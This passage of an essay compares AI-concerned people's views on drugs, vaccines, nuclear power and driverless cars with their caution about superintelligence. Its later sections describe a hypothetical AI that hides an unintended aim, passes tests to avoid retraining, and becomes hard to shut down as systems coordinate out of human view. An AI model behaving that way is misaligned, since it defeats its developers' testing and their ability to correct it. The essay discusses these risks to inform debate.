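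Medicine is only a partial exception, though, because Americans seem happier with AI in medical research than in patient care. In an earlier Pew poll, from August 2024, fewer than half of US adults (44%) expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 23% for how people do their jobs and 9% for elections. In December 2022, 60% told Pew they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments.

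These polls can't show whether the same individuals dislike several technologies at once. One sign that some do is that women are more wary than men of both AI and nuclear power, so a general caution about technology may well explain part of the public's concern. To find out how large that part is, researchers would have to ask the same people about both technologies and compare each person's answers.

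Judging by the available evidence, AI-concerned people in the LessWrong and effective altruist communities are probably more pro-technology than average. The evidence for this is strong on cryonics and the use of AI itself, and decent on modified crops. On nuclear power, it rests on what prominent people say. Most Americans now favour more nuclear power too, so an AI-concerned person who does isn't unusually enthusiastic.

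### Worried people who don't fit

All the evidence above about AI-concerned people comes from places where Yudkowsky's readers gather. Many people fear AI for reasons they found elsewhere, and the LessWrong censuses would miss nearly all of them.

Some people come to worry about AI through their work. In 2023 the Teamsters, the union that represents many American lorry drivers, backed a California bill to require a trained human aboard heavy driverless lorries. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The union was concerned about safety and jobs, not extinction, and it was objecting to the kind of narrow AI that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept. A driver who later comes to fear superintelligence has no obvious reason to drop the earlier objection.

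Religious concern about AI is different again. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI published in January 2025, even discussed autonomous weapons as an existential risk. The Catholic Church isn't hostile to science, and Catholics can readily support vaccines and nuclear power. But the Church rejects IVF and research that destroys embryos, and it would be very unlikely to approve of choosing embryos for their intelligence, a practice that some transhumanists worried about AI hope will help humanity survive it.

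Some on the American right see transhumanism as the main enemy. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. His programme *War Room* has had a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, who treats AI and the enhancement of human bodies as parts of the same threat. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants to stop AI partly so that people can be enhanced first. People who disagree about enhancement can still sign the same petition, though the disagreement may cause trouble for a political movement later.

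Environmentalists' objections to AI often begin with data centres. In December 2025 more than 230 groups, including Greenpeace, asked the US Congress for a moratorium on new data centres, citing their use of electricity and water. Greenpeace has also opposed nuclear power for decades, so powering them with reactors wouldn't satisfy it.

People who distrust technology companies are harder to classify. Someone who shares Gebru and Torres's worry about concentrated power might welcome a publicly owned vaccine but be suspicious of the same vaccine from a monopoly. Asking them whether they are for or against technology may not get a useful answer, because they care about who controls it.

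Andreessen's list of enemies is fairer to some of these people than to Yudkowsky. Nobody knows how many there are. A survey that recruits through LessWrong will mostly reach people who like LessWrong, and a poll of the whole public will put union members, clergy and AI researchers in the same "more concerned than excited" category.

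## What do they think caution has cost in medicine, energy and transport?

Yudkowsky complained about slow drug approval in 2008, when few people had heard of AI risk. Many others who worry about AI share the complaint and extend it to nuclear power and driverless cars. They think regulators focus on the people a new technology harms and largely overlook the people who die waiting for it.

Officials have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. Doctors can often identify a person killed by an approved drug, and then reporters can interview the family and politicians can ask who signed the approval. But if a good drug arrives two years late, nobody knows which of the patients who died in the meantime it would have saved, and they all seem to have simply died of their disease. The economist Alex Tabarrok says the victims of delay lie in an "invisible graveyard",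 a phrase he uses again in Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023).

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* distinguishes two kinds of error by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Regulators usually find out when they have approved a harmful drug, since patients fall ill and doctors report it. They may never find out that they rejected a useful one, because a drug that nobody takes produces no evidence. On this view, faster approval could cause hundreds of extra deaths and still be the right policy if it prevented thousands.

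### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and a regulator holds it back for two years to wait for another trial. If the drug works, the wait costs 20,000 lives. Whether the regulator made a mistake depends on how likely the drug was to be harmful, and how many people it would have killed before anyone noticed. Call the probability of harm *p* and the number of deaths *D*. On average, early approval saves lives if

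(1 − *p*) × 20,000 > *p* × *D*.

If *p* is 10%, the left side is 18,000, so *D* would have to be more than 180,000 for waiting to be better. Few drugs could kill that many people in two years without anyone noticing.

The calculation gives a different result early in testing. According to Works in Progress' *Why we didn’t get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), 94% of vaccines in development have failed. Most failures are useless rather than deadly, but if we assume for simplicity that all of them were harmful, the expected saving would be only 1,200 lives, and a product that killed about 1,280 people would cancel it out. The calculation therefore supports skipping a final trial that will probably confirm what everyone already believes, but gives little support for skipping trials altogether.

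In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market advocacy group FEE, Tabarrok praises an analysis by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo of how strict drug regulators should be. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated what that chance should be to minimise the total harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. In the later published version of their work, it was about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The subtitle of Tabarrok's article calls the FDA "far too conservative", but the analysis supports that for only some diseases, since its figure for prostate cancer is stricter than the usual standard.

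In 1962 the US Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked, not only that it was safe. Mulligan (2022) credits the economist Sam Peltzman with the first cost-benefit study of that law, in 1973. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more because companies introduced fewer new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. New drugs also became rarer in Britain in those years, so the American law probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

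Casey Mulligan adds that most people overlook the harm done by the substitutes people turn to when they can't get a vaccine. During the Covid-19 pandemic they closed schools, worked from home and cancelled medical appointments. Marginal Revolution points out that nobody had to show the FDA that any of this was safe or effective.

People can make this complaint without holding regulators in contempt. Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA* quotes Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who also writes about the dangers of AI, as saying that FDA officials are doing the best they can with their mandate. He thinks the people who wrote the mandate were doing their best too, because voters punish any politician whose relaxed rules lead to a visible death. If he is right, replacing the officials wouldn't help much.

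### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Human challenge trials are a favourite proposal for speeding up medical research. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate half the participants and wait for people to catch the disease. If 1% of unvaccinated people catch it in six months, the researchers need 10,000 unvaccinated participants to see 100 cases, plus 10,000 vaccinated ones. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose everyone. If half the unvaccinated volunteers become infected, 40 of them produce 20 cases within weeks.

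Malaria researchers have deliberately exposed volunteers to the disease for decades, since drugs can cure those who fall ill. Works in Progress describes a 1973 trial in which mosquitoes carrying parasites weakened by radiation bit three volunteers. Over the next seven months, researchers repeatedly exposed them to mosquitoes with healthy parasites, and one volunteer stayed completely protected. In a 1997 challenge trial, RTS,S, which later became the first malaria vaccine, protected six of seven volunteers, after a dozen or so other versions had mostly disappointed.

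That result led to field trials, but it made RTS,S look better than it was. When researchers gave the vaccine to men in the Gambia in 1998, it reduced infections by only 34% over four months, partly because protection faded. A challenge trial is good for choosing between candidates, but it can't detect a side effect that occurs once in 10,000 people, and a test on seven healthy adults provides little evidence about infants.

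A political movement formed around the idea during the Covid-19 pandemic. 1Day Sooner, founded in 2020, signed up tens of thousands of people willing to catch the virus for research. The group's supporters compared the risk to that of donating a kidney, as its co-founder Josh Morrison had done for a stranger. A healthy person in their twenties had perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from Covid, while about 3 in 10,000 living kidney donors die from the operation. Supporters argued that if society lets people take that risk to save one patient, it should let them take a smaller one to help millions.

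Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for Covid in 2020 and knew little about its long-term effects. They also feared that one volunteer's death could damage public trust in vaccines. These are reasonable worries, though the volunteers could hear about the medical risks and decide for themselves.

In March 2021, researchers at Imperial College London began a challenge trial, in which they deliberately exposed 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29 to the Covid virus. About half became infected, and nobody fell seriously ill. By then regulators had authorised several vaccines, because so many people were catching the virus that Pfizer's ordinary trial needed less than four months to produce its main result. An earlier challenge trial could have saved at most a few months. Even one month mattered when Covid was killing more than 10,000 people a day, but factories couldn't yet have made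 enough vaccine for most of them. Challenge trials would probably save more time with a disease that spreads slowly or that few companies want to pay to study.

### The malaria vaccine

The malaria vaccine RTS,S is a favourite example of deadly delay. In *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, writes that it spent 23 years "bogged down in clinical trials". He attributes six of those years to "precautions" by the World Health Organization after other regulators had approved it. Ngo thinks techno-optimism was right for nearly all of human history, but he rejects the label because of AI.

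His figure of 23 years is correct if the count runs from the first African trial in 1998 to WHO's recommendation in October 2021. Works in Progress gives the same figure, for 25 trials and pilot studies. The count could also start earlier, since GSK, the manufacturer, says research on an early version of the vaccine began in American adults in 1992.

Most of that time had little to do with WHO. By 2015 the vaccine had already spent 17 years in trials, compared with an average of about eight for vaccines. Researchers had no blood test that could predict who was protected, so they had to run field trials in many places. They tested older children before younger ones, in case of side effects. They also struggled to raise money, because the customers would be poor countries and GSK had promised not to make a profit. The last big trial ran from March 2009 to January 2014 and enrolled 15,459 children,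 according to PATH's *Malaria vaccine candidate has demonstrated efficacy over 3-4 years of follow-up*.

The figure of six years is also about right. The European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion in July 2015. That October, WHO's advisers asked for pilot projects before wider use, and WHO (2021) recommended the vaccine on 6 October 2021. "Approved" is a little strong, though, because the European agency was giving a scientific opinion on a product for use outside Europe. *Proposed framework for policy decision on RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine*, an official presentation, dates authorisation by the pilot countries' regulators to May 2018.

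WHO's advisers had reason to hesitate because children needed a fourth dose 18 months after the third, and nobody knew whether ordinary clinics could deliver it (WHO, 2015). Children in the trial who missed that dose had no overall reduction in severe malaria, because extra cases later offset their early protection.

There were also warning signs about safety. Twice as many children in the trial got the malaria vaccine as got the control vaccines, so if the malaria vaccine made no difference, the group that got it should have had twice as many of each event. The figures below come from WHO's *Malaria vaccine* (2016). Those for meningitis and cerebral malaria, a dangerous form that affects the brain, cover the first 20 months in children who joined at 5 to 17 months old. The figures for deaths cover both age groups.

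| Event | Control group | Expected with malaria vaccine, if no effect | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Cerebral malaria | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Deaths of girls | 33 | 66 | 123 |
| Deaths of boys | 56 | 112 | 95 |

WHO said all of these excesses could be due to chance. The meningitis cases had several different causes and didn't cluster after any dose. Vaccinated girls died at about the same rate as boys, so the unusual result was the low death rate among girls in the control group. But a vaccine that really doubled deaths among girls would have been a disaster, and the trial had not shown that RTS,S reduced deaths overall, so it was reasonable in 2015 to want more evidence.

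The time it took to get that evidence is harder to defend. Gavi's *Update malaria vaccine and next steps* (2015), a board paper from the organisation that funds vaccines for poor countries, estimated that the pilots would take three to five years and reach about a million children. WHO did not choose Ghana, Kenya and Malawi until April 2017, and the first children got their doses in 2019. More than three of the six years passed before the pilots produced any evidence. Works in Progress attributes this delay to having to raise more money and hire new staff. GSK put its manufacturing on hold in the meantime.

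After two years of vaccination, the pilots showed no increase in meningitis or in deaths among girls. A longer follow-up in 2026 found that introducing the vaccine reduced young children's deaths by 13% (plausible range about 3% to 23%). LSHTM's *Malaria vaccine averts 1 in 8 deaths in young children* notes that only about 40% of eligible children had received the fourth dose that WHO was worried about.

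The delay probably led to thousands of deaths, and perhaps tens of thousands. Models that WHO cited in 2016 predicted that vaccinating 100,000 children against malaria with four doses would prevent 200 to 700 deaths. The first allocation for wider use after the pilots was 18 million doses, enough for 4.5 million children. At the predicted rates, those doses would prevent 9,000 to 31,500 deaths. WHO warned that the models underestimated the late rise in severe malaria, so the lower figure may be the safer estimate.

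But a favourable decision in 2015 wouldn't have put doses into clinics that year. After the 2021 recommendation, more than two years passed before Cameroon became the first country outside the pilots to add RTS,S to its routine vaccinations. Doses were scarce, and in 2026 LSHTM still described money as a major barrier. Ngo's dates are largely right, but he blames WHO's precautions for a delay partly caused by slow fundraising.

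WHO can also move faster than its critics expect. In September 2023 Works in Progress said WHO would probably take several more years to approve R21, a newer vaccine that uses the same parasite protein. WHO recommended it less than a month later.

### Drugs that came too soon

Thalidomide is the classic case for caution. A West German company began selling it in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies around the world were born with damaged limbs or organs before the manufacturer withdrew it in late 1961. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data and never approved it. Only a small number of American babies were affected, mostly through samples that a drug company had given to doctors.

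Kelsey's caution prevented thousands of injuries that hardly anyone would have foreseen. Critics of the FDA reply that she was using powers the agency already had. The outcry over thalidomide helped pass the 1962 law, but that law added a requirement to prove that drugs worked, while thalidomide's main problem was that it was unsafe. This is a fair objection to using thalidomide to defend every later rule, but it doesn't strengthen the case for trusting companies' early safety data.

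A recent dispute concerns Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. The FDA approved it for four- and five-year-olds in June 2023, after a senior official, Peter Marks, overruled sceptical reviewers. A larger trial then missed its main goal, but Marks overruled his staff again in 2024 and extended approval to most older patients, including those who could no longer walk. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. The FDA later restricted the therapy to patients who could walk and added its strongest warning.

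Marks was thinking of the "invisible graveyard", the patients harmed by delays in approving drugs. Boys with Duchenne lose muscle they can't get back, and many parents begged the FDA not to wait. But the argument against delay assumes that the drug works, and the experts disagreed about whether this one did.

### Nuclear power

In energy, the best evidence that people fear the wrong technology is the number of deaths per unit of electricity produced. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data compares energy sources this way in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020, since updated). She counts deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

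| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Powering a town of 150,000 entirely with coal would kill about 25 people a year, while nuclear power would kill about one every 33 years.

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but people dispute how many Chernobyl killed. Ritchie uses about 430, while some estimates that include later cancers across a wider area come to around 9,000. The higher number would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.12, still far below gas. The comparison is therefore hard to overturn, although it leaves out the risk of accidents worse than any so far and the danger that civilian programmes help countries build bombs. It is also mainly an argument against fossil fuels. Wind and solar are about as safe as nuclear power, so building those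 instead wouldn't put more people at risk, provided they can supply electricity reliably.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany immediately shut down several working reactors and planned to close the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate how much each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports from neighbouring countries replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that most of the cost came from air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuels.

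Advocates often quote the 2019 working paper by Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, which put the harm from Germany's reactor closures at about $12 billion and 1,100 extra deaths a year. The published version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but the researchers still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. They take the growth of German wind and solar power as given. But the same political movement fought for renewables and against reactors, so a Germany that kept its reactors might have built fewer wind turbines.

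It is much less clear that regulation is the reason so few countries build new reactors cheaply. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney blames the rule that operators must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". He argues that if regulators call a precaution reasonable whenever a plant can afford it, any savings from better engineering go into more precautions, and nuclear power never gets cheaper than its rivals.

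Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun, Goksin Kavlak and colleagues studied nuclear construction costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). In the United States, later plants of the same design cost more than the first one, the opposite of what happens in most industries. More than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" expenses such as supervising workers, rather than from the reactor's hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. On recent projects, workers completed as little as a thirteenth of the work the industry had expected in the same time.

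Regulators may still be partly responsible, since supervisors may be filling in forms that a regulator demands, and workers may be slow because they are waiting for an inspector. But poor management can look exactly the same in the accounts. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the builders began before they had finished the detailed design, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. The two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a cost of roughly $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion.

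Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that the cost of building reactors in South Korea had fallen over several decades. Shangwei Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that Chinese costs fell sharply in the 2000s and then stayed fairly level. Both countries regulate reactors, but they also built the same designs repeatedly, with experienced suppliers and strong state support. Looser rules might make American reactors cheaper, but probably not without those other advantages.

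### Driverless cars

Human drivers kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, including around 40,000 in the United States. Many people who worry about advanced AI therefore welcome driverless cars, which run on narrow AI.

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues reported its record in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They compared crashes on Waymo trips with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, with crashes by human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. They counted every crash, whoever was to blame.

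Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, but that estimate is based on only a handful of crashes, so the plausible range is wide, from 39% to 99%.

Waymo paid for this research and its employees did it, but a peer-reviewed journal published it, and the company releases its crash data so that outsiders can repeat the calculations. Waymo's advantage would probably be smaller against a sober driver in a new car, because the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with worn brakes. On the other hand, human drivers don't report many of their minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

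Insurance claims provide a partial check on how safe driverless cars are. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, where it would have expected about 26 from human drivers. Waymo itself reported 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

These figures still can't establish how often Waymo's cars kill people. American drivers cause roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only one or two deaths in 127 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate, Waymo would need about 240 million miles without a death.

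Averages can also hide strange mistakes. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. The company recalled its software that December, but the district recorded more violations after the update. Federal investigators also opened inquiries into the violations. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. Regulators opened an investigation into that crash as well.

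Waymo's record doesn't show that its rivals' cars are safe. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and General Motors gave up on driverless taxis the next year. California's regulators let Waymo carry on, and treating the two companies differently looks sensible given what happened later.

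*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, models how delaying driverless cars would affect road deaths. It finds that allowing the cars when they are only 10% safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over the long run than waiting until they are nearly perfect, in some scenarios hundreds of thousands more. The result depends on how quickly people adopt the cars and how fast early use improves them, which nobody knew in 2017.

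Regulation explains little of the delay in driverless cars so far. Google began its project in 2009, and for most of the following decade the cars weren't good enough to drive alone. Regulation may now be causing more of the delay. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City after it failed to win enough support in the legislature. If Waymo's safety advantage holds up in new cities, more people will die on the roads because of decisions like that one.

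### Where the evidence is strong and where it is weak

The advocates' case is strongest when people already had good evidence and still waited, or gave up something that worked. Germany gained little safety by closing reactors with long safety records, and it burned more coal than it would have otherwise. The malaria pilots spent years waiting for staff and money, which did little for safety because nobody learned anything about the vaccine in that time.

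Their case is weaker when the time was spent finding out whether something worked. Most of the 23 years of malaria vaccine trials were spent this way, as were most of Waymo's early years. Elevidys shows what can happen when an official decides too soon that a treatment works. Advocates also tend to treat regulation as the only obstacle, although malaria vaccines were short of money and American reactors were badly managed.

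The estimates of lives lost are also less certain than they sound. The toll may well be large, but nobody can count it directly. Each estimate compares what happened with what would have happened if somebody had decided sooner, which requires guessing how quickly factories, clinics or customers would have responded.

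## Why do they treat AI differently from other technologies?

People who want regulators to approve drugs sooner accept that faster approval will harm some patients, because they expect delay to harm more. Many of them would still accept a long and expensive delay to superintelligence, because they think a failure could kill everyone, with no chance to try again. They also think that an AI, unlike a drug or a reactor, might hide its faults and pursue its own aims.

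### Who stands to lose

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish gambles by whose lives are at stake. They accept some gambles that endanger bystanders, as in industrial London, but not one that endangers the whole species, especially when the field is immature and the odds are awful.

If AI caused human extinction, it would kill more people than other technologies have, and it would also leave no later generations to benefit. London's smoke killed people who had never agreed to breathe it, but their neighbours and grandchildren became richer and eventually got cleaner air. Someone can weigh those deaths against those gains, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

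Even a small chance of extinction matters when so many lives are at stake. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 2%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 164 million deaths on average, which is more than the number of people who die worldwide from all causes in two years.

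But scope can't justify an exception on its own, because people can imagine almost anything ending the world. One sceptic asks whether physicists should have shut down the Large Hadron Collider in case it destabilised the universe. To justify treating AI differently, people who fear it also have to explain how it would cause such a disaster, and why the usual methods of making technology safe wouldn't prevent it.

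### No second try

Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators collect the wreckage, work out what broke, and tell manufacturers what to change. Malaria researchers tested many disappointing vaccines before they had one worth using. This method works only if people survive the failure, notice it, and have time to act on what they learn.

People who want to halt frontier AI think trial and error would fail once AI could overpower humanity. Developers can experiment with weak systems as often as they like, since they can switch off any that misbehave. But the first AI that could overpower humanity would differ from every system they had tested in the respect that matters, and if their methods failed on it, they couldn't correct them and start again.

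How much this should worry us depends on how gradually AI becomes dangerous. If its abilities grow slowly, developers will see many harmful but survivable failures and learn from each one, but if they jump, there may be few such warnings or none. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog thinks speed and visibility are the main differences between AI and nuclear power, because people can watch a reactor being built and have time to understand how it works.

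### Faults that hide

Alexander thinks a faulty AI, unlike a reactor with a cracked pipe, might try to hide its faults. He worries that it would seem to work well while waiting for its chance, and that people would run millions of copies before anyone realised they were all faulty.

An AI wouldn't need to hate anyone to behave like this. Suppose its training has left it with an aim its developers didn't intend, and it can work out that they would retrain it if they knew. Whatever the aim is, the AI is more likely to achieve it by passing their tests. Passing is then weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous AI that understood the situation would pass too.

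The disagreement is about whether models with hidden aims make mistakes that tests can catch. Repeated testing works very well if their mistakes are independent, but it's useless if they make none. Suppose 10% of new models have a hidden aim. If all of them fake their way through a test, the share among models that pass is still 10%. If half of them fail, the share falls to about 5%. After ten tests, each of which catches half of those remaining, it falls to about 1 in 9,000.

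Commenting on Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out that modern AI does nothing perfectly, and that image classifiers still mislabel pictures more than a decade after their breakthrough. He therefore doubts that an AI would keep up a flawless act until it took over. That's a good reason to expect some warning, but it is less reassuring if the dangerous behaviour appears only when an AI has a real opportunity to seize power, since developers can't safely create such an opportunity to test it.

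Aaronson doubts that a very intelligent AI would keep a monstrous aim. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Aaronson grants that this is possible but thinks it would take some effort to bring about. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and that the Allies attracted better scientists than the Nazis partly because their cause was better. He thinks an AI that had mastered moral philosophy might question an order to turn everyone into paperclips.

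This is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 1997, and the same reply applies. People who learn moral philosophy already have human feelings that it can influence, so we can learn little from their history about a mind without those feelings. Aaronson estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a chance at least as high that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He has since become more worried. In his 2025 post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that he failed to see as far ahead as the book's authors and should at least update his views.

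### When tools become agents

Richard Ngo gives probably the clearest account of how a techno-optimist can come to make an exception for AI. He thinks techno-optimism was right for almost all of human history, and he says people still badly underrate how much technology and free markets can do.

Ngo sees three older problems with techno-optimism. Technology has made wars more destructive, made large-scale oppression easier, and left the world more vulnerable to a single reckless or malicious act. He counts factory farming as oppression, and thinks humanity has avoided nuclear war through luck and individual courage. But these problems would not stop him from being a techno-optimist, because he thinks wealth has made wars rarer, cheap meat substitutes may end factory farming, and humanity might continue to cope, if imperfectly. He would also expect giving up on technology to do more harm than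 the problems it was meant to solve.

Ngo's view changes when he considers AI. While AI remains a tool, it will magnify both the benefits and the dangers of everything else people do, and Ngo says nobody knows which effect will be larger. Later, as people hand over longer and more complex tasks, AI systems will have to make more judgements about which outcomes are better. At some point it will make more sense to think of them as agents with values of their own than as tools.

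Techno-optimists expect good results because free people tend to use new tools to improve the world by human standards. If artificial agents make many of the decisions, those agents will improve it by their own standards. Ngo compares the danger to the trouble an employer has with staff who know far more than the employer does, though humans who are careless with AI might permanently lose control, not just money. Developers could at first shut down any AI they caught misbehaving, but that would get harder as businesses came to depend on AI systems and those systems began to coordinate in ways people couldn't follow.

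Ngo thinks the most likely outcome is that AI systems will act as wise teachers and help people live up to their own values. He still wants caution because humanity has no "reset button" if it loses control, and because humanity would gain little by going faster when it has so much time and space to expand into.

Ngo's argument explains why praise for vaccines and reactors doesn't carry over to AI. Noah Smith's case for technology, for example, depends on societies choosing how to use it, and doesn't cover a world in which something else makes those choices. But the case for treating AI as an exception is only as strong as the forecast that it will become more than a tool. If AI stays a tool, it is a powerful technology with the usual mixture of benefits and harms, of the kind Ngo would normally support.

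### The betting argument

In *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that someone can think technology is an excellent bet and still refuse to bet everything on it. He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet once a day on a coin toss. The gambler is slightly psychic and guesses right 75% of the time. A win doubles the stake and a loss forfeits it, so each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average.

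Staking everything every day gives the highest average, which after five days is $1,000 × 1.5⁵, or about $7,594. But the gambler has to win all five tosses to have anything left, so he has a 24% chance of ending up with $32,000 and a 76% chance of ending up with nothing. After 50 days, the chance of still having any money is about 1 in 1.8 million.

Staking $1 a day is safe but nearly pointless, as each bet gains 50 cents on average and five bets bring the total to $1,002.50. (Alexander gives $1,008, but he warns readers that he is bad at maths.)

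The Kelly criterion, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of the money each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. With a probability *p* of winning, the average growth rate per bet is

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. For *p* = 0.75, the gambler should stake half.

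| Daily stake | Average after five days | Most likely result | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,003 | 0% |
| Half | $3,052 | $2,531 | 0% |
| Everything | $7,594 | $0 | 76% |

Under the formula, a gambler should never stake everything unless a win is certain, because 2*p* − 1 is otherwise less than 1. A larger prize doesn't change this. When a win pays *b* times the stake, the best fraction is *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*, which stays below *p* however large *b* gets.

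Alexander thinks most technologies are like bets with smaller stakes. Leaded petrol, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer were bad losses, but society mostly recovered, and it gained much more from other inventions. Trying a technology that could destroy the world is like betting everything. He imagines trying ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, and expects that a few people would probably die in accidents while everyone else would live in safety and abundance. With ten technologies like AI and the same odds, the chance that all ten go well is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and everybody dies if any of them goes badly.

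### What the betting argument leaves out

Readers of Astral Codex Ten soon objected that whether to follow Kelly's formula depends on what the gambler values. A gambler who values every extra dollar equally should stake everything each day, because that gives the highest average outcome. Staking half is best for someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their money, so that going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $2,000 to $4,000. Other readers replied that the formula maximises long-run growth without any assumption about satisfaction. They're right about the mathematics, but the gambler still needs a reason to care more about long-run growth than about the average.

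Under Kelly's formula, any chance of extinction, however small, outweighs any possible gain, because the formula uses a logarithm and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. That would have ruled out the first vaccination, which Alexander jokingly gives a 0.000000001% chance of creating a germ that killed everyone. He accepts that people should sometimes take such risks, and he finds the prospect of a world that never tries to build AI "pretty depressing". But he can't use Kelly's formula to decide which risks of extinction to accept, so he still has to estimate how large the risk from AI is.

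The figure of 1 in 1,024 depends heavily on the estimate that each technology has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If the risk were 10% each, humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving all ten. At 2% each, the chance would be 82%, and at one in a million, 99.999%. The argument doesn't need ten technologies, because a single 50% chance of extinction would already be intolerable. Imagining ten is also odd, since people worried about AI usually say that nothing else is like superintelligence.

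One commenter used the Kelly criterion to argue against Alexander. The commenter wrote that AI research is many separate bets rather than one, including a chess program, an image generator and ChatGPT. Under the Kelly criterion, developers would start small, raise their stakes while the results are good, and cut back when they are bad. This is sensible as long as each loss is small and developers can see it. A deceptive AI would appear to be succeeding, which would persuade developers to raise the stakes.

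Others pointed out that leaving the casino isn't safe either. Suppose the gambler has $1,000, gangsters will kill anyone who can't pay them $2,000 by morning, and the only game on offer wins 30% of the time. Staking all $1,000 at once gives a 30% chance of living. Staking $100 at a time gives a chance of about 1 in 4,800, because the more bets the gambler makes, the more likely losses are to outnumber wins. Someone in a desperate position may be right to take one huge gamble.

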